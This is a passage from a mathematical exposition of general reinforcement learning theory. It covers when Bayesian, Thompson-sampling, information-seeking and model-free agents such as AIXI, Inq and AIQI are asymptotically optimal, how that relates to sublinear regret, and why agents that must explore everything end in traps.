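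The proof also needs infinitely many environments, because $T$ depends on the policy. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) shows that agents built on optimism, the principle behind UCRL2, are asymptotically optimal in any finite or compact class of environments.

No computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal for the full class. For any such policy, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 when the action differs from the one the policy would choose, and 0 otherwise. The policy always receives 0 there, although a reward of 1 is available at every step.

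With the discount $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, even an incomputable one. At step $t$, half of the remaining discount weight lies in the next $t$ steps. At step one million, a reward that takes another million steps to unlock may therefore be worth pursuing, but the agent has to explore for that long to check for it. If the agent runs such tests infinitely often, its average gap from the optimal value doesn't go to zero, and if it stops, it fails in an environment where the reward becomes available after the last test.

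For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly asymptotically optimal agent. It acts as if the true environment were the first one on its list that is consistent with its history, and interrupts this with bursts of exploration.

### Bayes-optimal agents stop exploring too soon

In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that no Bayes-optimal agent, whatever its prior, is weakly optimal in all computable environments. This disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI, which is Bayes-optimal, was weakly optimal in all of them. Leike gives a short version of the proof.

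In environment $\mu$, a safe action gives a reward of one half per step. Exploring at step $t$ sends the agent through a corridor without rewards and then back to the start. Crossing the corridor takes one effective horizon at tolerance $1/t$, so the agent's value on entering it is at most $1/t$.

Suppose the agent explores infinitely often. As explained earlier, its estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value, which approaches zero at the times it explores, so the estimate must approach zero at those times too. But $\mu$ is deterministic and fits the record perfectly, so its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight $w(\mu)$. The safe action is worth one half in $\mu$, so the agent's estimate of the best available value is always at least $w(\mu)/2$. This is a contradiction, so the agent explores only finitely often. For example, if $w(\mu)$ is 0.001, the estimate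 never drops below 0.0005, but entering the corridor after step 2,000 is worth less than that in $\mu$.

Another environment is identical to $\mu$ until the agent has explored for the last time, but exploring after that leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent keeps taking the safe action, so its value gap is one half on every later step. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

The result doesn't contradict Hutter's theorem that the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimizing if any policy is, because no policy could continue from this history and do well in both environments. The history is the same in both, but exploring is almost worthless in one and optimal in the other.

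### A prior that enforces any policy

Orseau's agent explores for a while before it stops, but a Bayes-optimal agent with a bad prior may never explore at all. Leike and Hutter showed this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* with their "dogmatic prior", which can keep AIXI following almost any computable policy $\pi$.

The construction starts from an ordinary Bayes mixture $\xi$. Every environment $\nu$ in the class has a copy $\rho_\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\nu$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. Since $\pi$ is computable, the copies belong to the class too. The new prior moves a share $1-\varepsilon$ of each environment's weight to its copy, so every environment still has positive weight.

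While the agent follows $\pi$, an environment and its copy predict exactly the same percepts, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other. The agent therefore always believes that a deviation leads to hell with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. By its own estimate, the value of deviating is at most

$$\varepsilon \cdot 1 + (1-\varepsilon)\cdot 0 = \varepsilon.$$

Obeying $\pi$ is worth $V_\xi^\pi(h)$, the same as under the old prior. As long as this is more than $\varepsilon$, the agent obeys.

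For example, suppose a robot earns 0.02 per step in the hall, and the original prior makes it almost certain that the kitchen pays 1. If $\pi$ is the policy of staying in the hall and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the robot never goes to the kitchen. Because it believes the threat, it never makes the visit it would need to disprove it.

Leike notes that a dogmatic prior can make a Bayes-optimal agent fail even in ergodic finite MDPs if the effective horizon is bounded. Hutter's positive result for these MDPs requires a growing horizon.

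### Thompson sampling

An agent that always weighs all its hypotheses together can keep deciding against the same experiment. Thompson sampling acts on one hypothesis at a time. The version that Leike and colleagues study repeats two steps:

1. Draw an environment $\rho$ at random, with the current posterior weights as probabilities.
2. Follow the optimal policy for $\rho$ for one effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$, where the tolerances $\varepsilon_t$ decrease to zero.

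If $\rho$ promises more reward than the true environment can give, the agent will be disappointed and learn something. If $\rho$ promises too little, following its optimal policy may teach the agent nothing. But the agent also keeps drawing environments whose optimal policies do well in the true one, and their rewards contradict the pessimistic hypotheses. For deterministic environments, this reasoning is close to a proof. In random ones, rewards may be low by bad luck, so Leike and colleagues use a different argument to prove that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean in every countable class that contains the true environment:

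1. The mixture's forecasts of what will happen under the agent's own policy converge to the truth. Eventually, all hypotheses that retain noticeable posterior weight make nearly the same forecasts for this policy.
2. The posterior weights converge, so almost all the weight ends up on a finite set of hypotheses, each with a weight that stays above some $w_{\min} > 0$.
3. The agent draws any given hypothesis $\nu$ from this set with probability at least $w_{\min}$, and draws it twice in a row with probability at least $w_{\min}^2$. (Two draws matter because the horizon from a step in mid-phase extends into the next phase.) If two hypotheses disagreed by $d$ about the results of $\nu$'s optimal policy, they would disagree by at least $w_{\min}^2 d$ about the agent's own behaviour. By the first step, $d$ must therefore become small.
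4. The true environment $\mu$ and the sampled environment $\rho$ then nearly agree on the value of each other's optimal policies. For any $\beta > 0$, with probability as close to 1 as we like at late enough steps,

$$V_\mu^* \;\le\; V_\rho^{\pi_\mu^*} + 3\beta \;\le\; V_\rho^* + 3\beta \;\le\; V_\mu^{\pi_\rho^*} + 6\beta.$$

The policy the agent has drawn is therefore within $6\beta$ of the optimum. The third step shows why the theorem gives no convergence rate. If $w_{\min}$ is 0.001, the hypotheses must agree about the agent's own behaviour to within $10^{-8}$ before it follows from the proof that they agree about each candidate policy to within 0.01.

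In the two-button box, strict alternation leaves open whether every right press is rewarded or only those that equalise the totals. Thompson sampling settles this. With equal weights on the two rules, the agent samples the first rule half the time and then presses only the right button. If the second rule, the counting rule, is true, the first press already refutes the sampled rule. But the agent resamples only at the end of the horizon, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a tolerance of 0.01 it makes 458 more right presses without reward. It then needs 460 left presses before another right press is rewarded.

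This commitment also prevents strong optimality. In a counterexample by Leike and colleagues, a safe action yields a reward of one half per step, and a detour yields none. In environment $\nu_\infty$, the detour never leads to a higher reward. For $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, completing the detour in $\nu_k$ gives access to a higher reward from step $k$ on. If $\nu_\infty$ is the true environment, the agent can never rule out the environments with large $k$, so it keeps sampling one of them and taking the detour.

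After the first step of the detour, the optimal action in $\nu_\infty$ is to turn back immediately, which has value $\gamma/2$. The agent continues instead, so its value is at most $\gamma^2/2$. The gap is at least $(\gamma-\gamma^2)/2$, or about 0.005 for $\gamma = 0.99$, and it recurs infinitely often with probability 1. Leike and colleagues expect that resampling at every step could achieve strong optimality under strong assumptions on the discount. They leave open whether their version is weakly optimal.

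An agent that eventually becomes optimal may do badly for a long time first. Suppose there are 1,001 slot machines. The first pays 0.999, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and each of the other 1,000 machines is equally likely to be the best, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first machine forever and earns 0.001 less per pull than the best machine pays. A Thompson sampler that draws again after every failed pull tries about 500 machines before it finds the best one. It then needs about half a million pulls to catch up with the Bayes-optimal agent.

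### Exploring for information

A more direct remedy is to make a Bayes-optimal agent explore when it still has something to learn. Lattimore's BayesExp measures how much it has left to learn by expected information gain, which is how much it expects its uncertainty about the environment to fall. For example, telling apart two equally likely environments gains one bit. If some policy is expected to gain more than a threshold $\varepsilon_t$ within the next effective horizon, BayesExp follows the most informative policy for that whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal step.

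BayesExp is weakly optimal if $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ grows more slowly than $t$. This condition makes sense because the agent has only a limited amount of information to gain. A prior over 1,024 equally likely environments contains 10 bits of uncertainty, so with $\varepsilon_t$ fixed at 0.01, the agent runs at most 1,000 exploration phases on average over the prior. If each lasts 459 steps, exploration takes up at most 459,000 steps on average, a vanishing share of an endless run. BayesExp must let $\varepsilon_t$ go to zero to become fully optimal, and the condition ensures that it does so slowly enough.

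BayesExp is deterministic, so it cannot be strongly optimal in all computable environments. When Leike and colleagues published in 2016, nobody knew whether a randomised policy could be. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) showed that one can, in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, with an agent called the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq.

Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length. An $m$-step expedition is the plan for $m$ steps with the largest expected information gain. At each step, Inq may take the next action of an expedition that starts now, or of one that started up to $m-1$ steps ago. It does so with probability

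$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\, V^{\mathrm{IG}}\right\},$$

where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the expedition's expected information gain and $\eta$ is a constant. With the remaining probability it takes the Bayes-optimal action. There are $m$ possible starting times for each length $m$, and adding the first terms over all of them gives at most 1, so the probabilities are consistent.

Inq decides at every step whether to explore instead of committing to a whole expedition, so a long detour is never certain in advance. Cohen and colleagues explain that if an agent were locked into long expeditions, its value would drop sharply infinitely often.

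Inq's prior has finite entropy, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. If the expected gain from an expedition did not go to zero, Inq would complete that expedition infinitely often and gain more than this finite amount, which is impossible. The expected gain from every expedition therefore goes to zero, and so does the total probability of exploring.

The expected gain also measures how much the hypotheses' predictions of an expedition's outcome still differ. Since even the most informative plan of each length has an expected gain of almost zero, the mixture's predictions are accurate for every plan of that length, including plans Inq will not follow. When the effective horizon is bounded, as under geometric discounting, accurate predictions for a fixed number of steps are enough to choose nearly optimal actions. The value gap then goes to zero with probability 1.

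Inq takes each action of a given ten-step expedition with probability at most $1/1{,}100$. If no other draw or Bayes-optimal choice happens to produce the same actions, Inq has less than a one in $10^{30}$ chance of completing the expedition on a given attempt.

### An agent without a model of the environment

All the agents described so far keep a list of possible environments. Many reinforcement learning algorithms used in practice are model-free, meaning they learn how good actions are without predicting what the environment will do. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, is the first model-free agent with a proof of approximate asymptotic optimality in general environments.

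AIQI predicts the return of each available action, which is the discounted sum of its next $H$ rewards. It rounds returns down to multiples of $1/M$ and predicts them with a Bayes mixture over return-predictors, which are rules that assign probabilities to returns given the history. It takes the action with the highest predicted return with probability $1-\tau$ and a random action with probability $\tau$, so its exploration never fades as Inq's does.

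The agent doesn't know the return from a step until $H$ steps have passed. AIQI therefore rotates among $N \ge H$ separate mixtures. Each one handles every $N$th step, so the returns from all its earlier steps are available by its next turn.

The theorem guarantees strong optimality up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$, meaning that with probability 1 the value gap eventually stays below any given level above $\varepsilon$. The designer chooses $\varepsilon$ in advance and sets the other parameters to match. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the theorem requires a random action on at most one step in 10,000, at least 10,000 levels of return, a return horizon of 917 steps and at least 1,307 mixtures.

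The proof first shows that the predicted returns become accurate for AIQI's own policy. AIQI then takes nearly the best next action, given how it will behave afterwards. Kim and Lee show that if this holds along every plan the agent might follow, no plan can be much better than its policy, because any large advantage would require an improvement at some single step within the horizon.

Constant random exploration gives every plan a positive probability of occurring, so the predictions must become accurate along all of them. But with two actions and the parameters above, the proof covers plans of up to 391 steps, and the lower bound on the probability of such a plan is about $10^{-1682}$. The prediction error must become comparably small before the bound applies.

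### The grain of truth

The agents that model the environment need the true environment to be in their class. AIQI instead needs its class of return-predictors to contain the true distribution of its own returns. This distribution depends on AIQI's actions, which in turn depend on the mixture over that class. Kim and Lee call the requirement a grain of truth, a term from game theory, where a player's prior must give positive weight to the strategies the other players use.

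The class of all computable predictors, for example, doesn't obviously satisfy this condition. A mixture over all of them is not itself computable, so AIQI's behaviour and the resulting distribution of returns may lie outside the class. One solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the outputs of programs that can themselves consult the oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering at random where no definite answer would be consistent. AIQI's true return distribution is in the class if the class contains every predictor that a program with access to the oracle can approximate, and the environment is of the same kind. AIQI must also be allowed to break ties between equally good actions at random.

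The same problem arises when several learners share an environment, because each must learn an environment that includes the others. Kim and Lee prove that if every agent is an AIQI agent with a grain of truth, the agents' policies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its own policy. Leike proves a similar result for agents based on Thompson sampling.

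Kim and Lee also apply the technique to Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that learns one model of the environment and another of its own behaviour. They add constant random exploration and prove that the resulting agent is optimal up to a tolerance, without the strong assumptions the original proof needed.

AIQI may not be self-optimizing when it takes over from another agent. In Kim and Lee's example, rewards arrive only at the end of short episodes. Choosing action 1 throughout an episode earns 1, starting with action 1 and then deviating earns 0, and starting with any other action earns 0.2. Suppose the previous agent kept to action 1 for the whole episode in only one of every ten episodes it started that way. Starting with action 1 then earned that agent 0.1 on average, while every other start earned 0.2. AIQI learns these averages and avoids action 1, although it could earn 1 in every episode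 by sticking with it.

### The guarantees compared

Each guarantee in the table below assumes that the class contains the true environment or, for AIQI, that the predictors contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean, which doesn't imply weak optimality, although Cohen and colleagues describe the method as weakly optimal. For the large countable classes, the theorems don't limit how long the value gap can take to become small. For any time limit, the class of all computable environments contains some in which a better reward becomes available only later.

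| Agent | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal agents, including AIXI | not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments | any positive prior |
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | weak | deterministic computable environments, geometric discounting |
| Optimistic agents | asymptotic optimality | finite or compact class |
| BayesExp | weak | countable class, horizon grows more slowly than $t$ |
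| Thompson sampling | in mean | countable class, no extra condition on the discount |
| Inq | strong | countable class, bounded horizon, prior with finite entropy |
| AIQI | strong, up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$ | grain of truth, discount weights that shrink at least geometrically |

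## From asymptotic optimality to sublinear regret

An asymptotically optimal learner can have linear regret, because asymptotic optimality compares the learner only with what is still achievable after its own history. Leike and colleagues showed that every policy that is optimal in mean has sublinear regret in environments where the best value still available depends less and less on what the learner has done so far.

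### Recovery within the effective horizon

Let $\pi_\mu^*$ be the policy that maximises discounted value in the true environment $\mu$. The environment is recoverable in the discounted sense if

$$\sup_{\pi}\,\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi_\mu^*}[V_\mu^*(h_{<t})] - \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}[V_\mu^*(h_{<t})]\,\Bigr| \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

The condition compares two agents that both know the environment and act optimally from step $t$ on. Before step $t$, one also acted optimally, while the other followed the worst possible policy. The difference between their expected values must go to zero as $t$ grows. The worst policy can differ for each $t$, so the condition covers mistakes made just before step $t$, however large $t$ is.

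Suppose a robot earns 1 per step, but a wrong turn leads into a corridor that gives no reward and takes 100 steps to leave. If the robot takes the wrong turn just before step $t$, it loses the share of the discount weight that falls on the next 100 steps:

$$1 - \frac{\Gamma_{t+100}}{\Gamma_t}.$$

With geometric discounting and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$ at every step. The environment is therefore not recoverable, although it contains no trap. With the weights $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, the remaining weight $\Gamma_t$ is about $2e^{-\sqrt t}$, and the gap falls from about 0.39 at step 10,000 to 0.05 at step 1,000,000. The wrong turn still loses 100 rewards, but they make up a shrinking share of the remaining weight.

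This happens because the effective horizon grows. For these weights the ratio $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t$ is about $e^{\sqrt t - \sqrt{t+k}}$. It drops to the tolerance $\varepsilon$ when $\sqrt{t+k} = \sqrt t + \ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Squaring both sides gives

$$H_t(\varepsilon) \approx 2\sqrt t\,\ln(1/\varepsilon) + (\ln(1/\varepsilon))^2.$$

Leike and colleagues omit the factor 2 from this formula, and Leike repeats the omission. At step 10,000 with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the horizon is about 942 steps. Without the factor, the formula gives 482, but about 9% of the weight lies beyond that point. The error does not affect their theorem, because both versions grow like $\sqrt t$.

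In a communicating MDP with diameter $D$, an informed agent can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average and then do what it would have done from there. If the discount weights never increase, this delay loses at most

$$D\,\frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma_t}$$

in value. For the weights above, this is about $D/(2\sqrt t)$, which goes to zero. Under geometric discounting it is $D(1-\gamma)$ at every step. A fixed horizon therefore requires the environment to allow faster and faster recovery, which ordinary corridors do not. A bandit is recoverable under any discount, because no action in it has a lasting effect.

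Leike and colleagues state that every weakly communicating finite POMDP is recoverable if the horizon grows without limit, but give no proof. (Leike uses "weakly communicating" to mean that some policy leads from any state to any other, which most authors call communicating.) The argument for MDPs does not carry over directly, because an agent that knows all the rules of a POMDP may still not know which hidden state it is in.

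Recoverability is weaker than ergodicity in that it concerns only the reward the optimal policy can still obtain, whereas ergodicity, as Leike defines it, requires every policy to keep returning to every state. But it is stronger in another respect, because an ergodic MDP may fail to be recoverable under geometric discounting. Suppose only the hall in the loop of three rooms gives a reward. A robot that always drives slowly is in the hall less often than one that lingers only there, so its expected optimal value stays lower by a fixed amount.

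### Two conditions with the same name

Ryabko and Hutter's recoverability condition requires the best long-run average reward to stay attainable with probability one, and it allows recovery to take any length of time. The discounted condition requires the agent to recover most of the value within its effective horizon, but only in expectation.

The row of slot machines in which only arm 0 pays meets Ryabko and Hutter's condition, although a learner that has climbed for $t$ steps needs about $t$ steps to get back. If the horizon grows more slowly than $t$, nearly all the remaining discount weight is gone before the learner returns to arm 0. With the weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, a learner that starts back at step 10,000 can still collect only about $10^{-18}$ of the value that was available at that step.

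Conversely, an environment can be recoverable in the discounted sense without meeting Ryabko and Hutter's condition, which requires the best average reward to be a fixed number. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides whether every reward will be 1 or every reward will be 0, whatever the agent does. All policies leave the same expected value, so the environment is recoverable, but the best average reward depends on the toss.

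Discounted recoverability therefore depends on both the environment and the discount. If $k$ bad actions take $k^{0.9}$ steps to undo, the loss is small enough for value-stability. But after a million steps of bad actions, recovery takes about 250,000 steps, far longer than the horizon of about 9,200 under the weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$. A discount whose horizon grows like $t^{0.95}$ would make the same environment recoverable.

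### The theorem and its proof

The theorem places three conditions on the discount:

1. Every weight $\gamma_t$ is positive.
2. The weights never increase.
3. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, the horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$ grows more slowly than $t$.

Geometric discounting and the weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ both qualify. Leike and colleagues prove that if the discount meets these conditions, $\mu$ is recoverable in the discounted sense, and $\pi$ is asymptotically optimal in mean in $\mu$, then

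$$\frac{R_m(\pi,\mu)}{m} \to 0.$$

For the proof, let $\pi_m$ be a policy with the highest expected total reward over the first $m$ steps. Let $d_k$ be the expected reward of $\pi_m$ at step $k$ minus that of $\pi$. The regret is then $d_1 + \cdots + d_m$. Optimality in mean does not immediately bound this sum, because it concerns discounted rewards from one history, while regret adds up undiscounted rewards from two different histories.

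1. Recoverability makes the two histories comparable. After $t-1$ steps, the expected optimal value under either policy is close to what it would be under $\pi_\mu^*$. The difference between $\pi$ and $\pi_m$ therefore goes to zero as $t$ grows, at a rate that does not depend on $m$.
2. Optimality in mean closes the value gap. From its own history, $\pi$ gets nearly all of the optimal value in expectation, and $\pi_m$ cannot get more than the optimal value from its history. For any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is therefore a step $t_0$, the same for all $m$, such that
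$$\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k d_k < \varepsilon \quad\text{for all } t \ge t_0.$$
3. A lemma turns these discounted differences into a bound on regret:
$$\sum_{k=1}^m d_k \;\le\; t_0 + (m+1-t_0)\,\varepsilon + H_m(\varepsilon)\cdot\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

After we divide by $m$, the first term goes to zero as $m$ grows, and so does the third, because the horizon grows more slowly than $m$. Only $\varepsilon$ remains, and we can make it as small as we like.

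The first term in the lemma allows for a loss of one unit at each step before $t_0$. The second term comes from adding up the discounted inequalities for $t = t_0, \ldots, m$, each multiplied by a factor chosen so that every $d_k$ counts exactly once. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor is 100 for the first inequality and 1 for each later one. The third term bounds the error from rewards after step $m$, which appear in every inequality but are not part of the regret.

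Suppose that, for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the inequality in the second step holds from step $t_0 = 10{,}000$ onward. Under the weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, the bound after a million steps is then about $10{,}000 + 9{,}900 + 9{,}400 = 29{,}300$, or just under 3% of the maximum total reward. We cannot calculate $t_0$ from the theorem.

### What the discount conditions do

If some weights are zero, a policy can give up the rewards at those steps without lowering its value. For example, if one button gives reward 1, the other gives 0, and odd steps have zero weight, a learner can press the bad button on every odd step and still be optimal. Its regret over $m$ steps is then $m/2$. A similar problem arises if the weights on odd steps are positive but shrink quickly relative to the weights on neighbouring steps.

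Discounted value and average reward can also have different limits when the discount weights oscillate smoothly. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006), the source of the lemma's method, considers one reward of 1, then two of 0, three of 1, four of 0 and so on. The average reward converges to one half. But under the weights $(2+\cos(\pi\sqrt{2t}))/t^2$, the discounted value converges to $1/2 - 1/\pi \approx 0.18$, because the weights peak during the runs of zeros. Hutter proves that if the weights never increase, the two limits are equal whenever both exist.

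The third condition excludes $\gamma_t = 1/t^2$, whose horizon grows in proportion to $t$. Leike and colleagues warn that a policy might then repeatedly spend a constant fraction of its horizon exploring. But each such phase would lose a constant fraction of the value, so the policy could be optimal in mean only if these phases became increasingly unlikely.

A small change to the proof covers horizons that grow linearly. Regret depends only on the first $m$ steps, so we can let $\pi_m$ switch to $\pi_\mu^*$ after step $m$. Recoverability then ensures that, from then on, $\pi_m$ gets nearly as much discounted value as $\pi$, or more. This reduces the error from rewards after step $m$ to at most a small fraction of the horizon instead of the whole horizon. With $\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$, the bound on regret becomes about $t_0 + 3\varepsilon m$ for large $m$, which is enough for sublinear regret.

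The theorem fails when the horizon grows faster than linearly. One example uses the weights $1/(t\ln^2 t)$ from step 2 on and a learner that presses the bad button from step $2^{n^2}$ until the step number has doubled, for $n = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, and the good one otherwise. These runs become so rare relative to the horizon that the value gap goes to zero, but at the end of each run the learner has pressed the bad button in at least half of all its steps. Hutter constructs similar reward sequences for every non-increasing discount whose horizon, suitably measured, is not bounded by a multiple of $t$.

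Choosing a discount therefore involves a trade-off. A longer horizon makes more environments recoverable, but if the horizon grows too fast, a good discounted value no longer implies a good average reward.

| Weights | Horizon | Value gap in the 100-step corridor | Value gap after $t$ steps up the row of arms | Does optimality in mean imply sublinear regret in recoverable environments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
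| $0.99^t$ | constant | stays at 0.63 | goes to 1 | yes |
| $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ | like $\sqrt t$ | goes to 0 | goes to 1 | yes |
| $1/(t(t+1))$ | like $t$ | goes to 0 | goes to 1/2 | yes, with the modified proof |
| $1/(t\ln^2 t)$ | faster than $t$ | goes to 0 | goes to 0 | not always |

### Sublinear regret without asymptotic optimality

The converse of the theorem is false. Leike and colleagues' counterexample is the learner described earlier that presses the bad button at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its regret grows only logarithmically, but it is not optimal in mean under geometric discounting.

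Even with a growing horizon, sublinear regret does not imply optimality in mean. Under the weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, a single bad press eventually has little effect on the learner's value, but the learner can press the bad button for a whole effective horizon each time. Its value then repeatedly falls almost to zero, while its regret grows only like $\sqrt m$. Sublinear regret allows long runs of bad presses if they are rare enough, whereas optimality in mean requires that such a run become unlikely at every late step.

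### Linear regret without ignorance

The theorem also applies to $\pi_\mu^*$, because its value gap is always zero. So in a recoverable environment, the informed agent that maximises discounted reward has sublinear regret. This needs proof because regret is defined with undiscounted reward, and the result can be false without recoverability.

Suppose going left on the first step gives a reward of 1 for 459 steps and then 0 forever, while going right gives 0.9 forever. With $\gamma = 0.99$, going left is worth just over 0.99 and going right is worth 0.9, so the informed agent goes left. After a million steps it has 459 units of reward instead of 900,000. It knew this would happen, but gave almost no weight to the later rewards. The weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ lead to the same choice, because their horizon is still short on the first step and grows only after the agent has chosen.

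This example also shows why the definition of recoverability uses an absolute value. After step 459, the discounted-optimal policy is in the worse position, and an environment in which the optimal policy does permanent damage is also not recoverable.

Short-sightedness can cause linear regret even without a trap. Suppose a robot earns 0.5 per step in its current room, and a 500-step corridor, which it can walk in either direction, leads to a room that gives 1 per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, crossing is worth only $0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$, compared with 0.5 for staying, so even a robot that knows all this stays put, and its regret grows like $0.5m$. Under the weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, it crosses at about step 130,000, and its regret stops growing at about 65,000.

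*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) shows this kind of switch in simulation. A planning agent whose horizon grew over time took an immediate reward at first, then began to collect a delayed one and kept doing so.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, call recoverability necessary because even the optimal policy may have linear regret without it. The theorem therefore needs some such assumption, but regret is not linear in every environment that fails the condition. In the 100-step corridor under geometric discounting, for example, the informed robot never takes the wrong turn and has no regret.

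### Which learners and environments the theorem covers

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class, so it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of the class if the discount meets the three conditions. Leike and colleagues conclude that every countable class of recoverable environments is learnable.

The result for Thompson sampling is slightly stronger than this, because only the true environment has to be recoverable. The class can also contain environments with traps, and the learner can start without assuming that its own environment is recoverable. Ryabko and Hutter's theorem requires every environment in the class to be value-stable.

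The theorem is less useful for some other learners. Inq is strongly optimal and therefore optimal in mean, but its guarantee requires a bounded horizon, and under geometric discounting even an MDP with a single corridor may not be recoverable. Kim and Lee prove only that AIQI's value gap eventually stays below about $\varepsilon$, so AIQI does not meet the theorem's premise. With this weaker guarantee, the theorem's proof limits AIQI's long-run loss per step to about $\varepsilon$ in a recoverable environment. AIQI's constant exploration produces linear regret in the two-button bandit. If it acts at random on one step in 10,000, it keeps pressing the bad button at least once every 20,000 steps on average.

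The theorem also gives no rate, and no single rate could hold for all recoverable environments. For example, suppose a lock has two buttons and opens when the last 40 presses match a secret code. It gives no reward until it opens, then a reward of 1 per step forever. A wrong press does no lasting harm, because the learner can always enter the code from the beginning. This environment is therefore recoverable with a growing horizon.

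There are about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ possible codes, and a billion presses can test at most a billion of them. For any learner, some code has less than a 0.1% chance of being entered in that time. If that code opens the lock, the learner's expected regret after a billion steps is more than 99.9% of the maximum total reward. Thompson sampling will eventually open the lock, and its average loss per step will go to zero, but a longer code can delay this beyond any fixed number of steps.

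## Why agents that must explore everything end in traps

A learner facing a lock with a secret code can try one code after another, because a wrong code does no lasting harm. But if some sequence of presses destroys the learner, the same persistence is fatal. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that asymptotic optimality requires this persistence. In almost any environment that is not close to perfect, an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so.

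### The premises

The main theorem concerns strongly optimal agents, whose value gap goes to zero with probability 1. It has three premises:

1. The class contains every environment whose probabilities a program can compute, and the true environment $\mu$ is one of them.
2. The agent's policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal in every environment of the class.
3. The true environment meets the No Heaven Assumption, which requires that, with probability 1,

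$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}) \ne 1.$$

Values never exceed 1, so the assumption means that the agent's value eventually stays below some fixed number less than 1. The agent can still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often. For example, if it receives 0 on every hundredth step and 1 on all others, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ its value never rises above 0.995. Even an environment with such high rewards therefore meets the assumption.

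### Why the agent must try everything

Suppose a robot earns 0.9 per step in a kitchen, and pressing a red button there gives no reward for one step and has no other effect. Could a strongly optimal robot press the button $n$ times and then never again?

The class also contains an environment $\nu$ that is identical to $\mu$ until press number $n+1$ and gives a reward of 1 forever after. Since $\mu$ is computable, so is $\nu$. A robot that stops after $n$ presses sees the same history in both environments. In $\nu$ the optimal value is 1 and the robot's value is at most 0.9, so the gap stays at 0.1 or more and the robot is not strongly optimal. This is true for every $n$, so a strongly optimal robot must press the button infinitely often.

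Randomising does not change this. If the robot has a positive probability of never pressing again, then on the histories where it never does, the chance of a future press goes to zero, and so does the contribution of the reward from pressing to the robot's value.

The same reasoning applies to longer sequences of actions. The robot presses the button infinitely often, and after each single press, one more would complete a pair. If it completed only $n$ pairs, it would repeatedly pass up the chance to reach heaven in an environment where pair $n+1$ leads there. It must therefore complete infinitely many pairs, and likewise infinitely many triples, and so on.

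Cohen and colleagues call the general result the Try Everything Lemma. It applies to any situation that a program can recognise from the history and any course of action that a program can compute. If the situation occurs infinitely often, then with probability 1 a strongly optimal agent follows that course of action from it infinitely often, for any fixed number of steps.

This requirement forces the robot to press the button 100 times in a row infinitely often. With $\gamma = 0.99$, however, a heaven 100 presses away is worth only 0.37, so a robot that knew of one would stay in the kitchen and earn 0.9.

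Lattimore and Hutter wrote in 2011 that a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop exploring. A randomising agent can almost stop exploring and still satisfy the lemma, for example by pressing the button with probability $1/t$ at step $t$.

### From trying everything to destruction

In the theorem, an event is any set of infinite histories. It is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring and, each time, a fixed, computable course of $k$ steps would bring the event about with probability at least $\varepsilon > 0$, where $k$ and $\varepsilon$ are the same every time. Otherwise, the event becomes inaccessible.

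The theorem states that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If an event stays accessible, the agent follows the dangerous course infinitely often, by the lemma. The probability that the event has still not happened after $N$ separate attempts is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N,$$

which goes to zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it falls below 1% after 459 attempts.

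Cohen and colleagues apply this to the destruction of the agent and call the agent incapacitated if its destruction becomes inaccessible. They deliberately leave the definition of destruction open. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that later percepts no longer depend on the agent's actions. They even suggest defining it by whether a particular person, after reading the history, would say the agent seemed destroyed. The theorem holds for any of these definitions.

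The theorem applies to the sealed cellar, a trap that gives 0 per step while the kitchen gives 0.9. The robot can enter the cellar from the kitchen at any step, so a strongly optimal robot eventually does. Its regret then grows linearly, although its value gap is zero.

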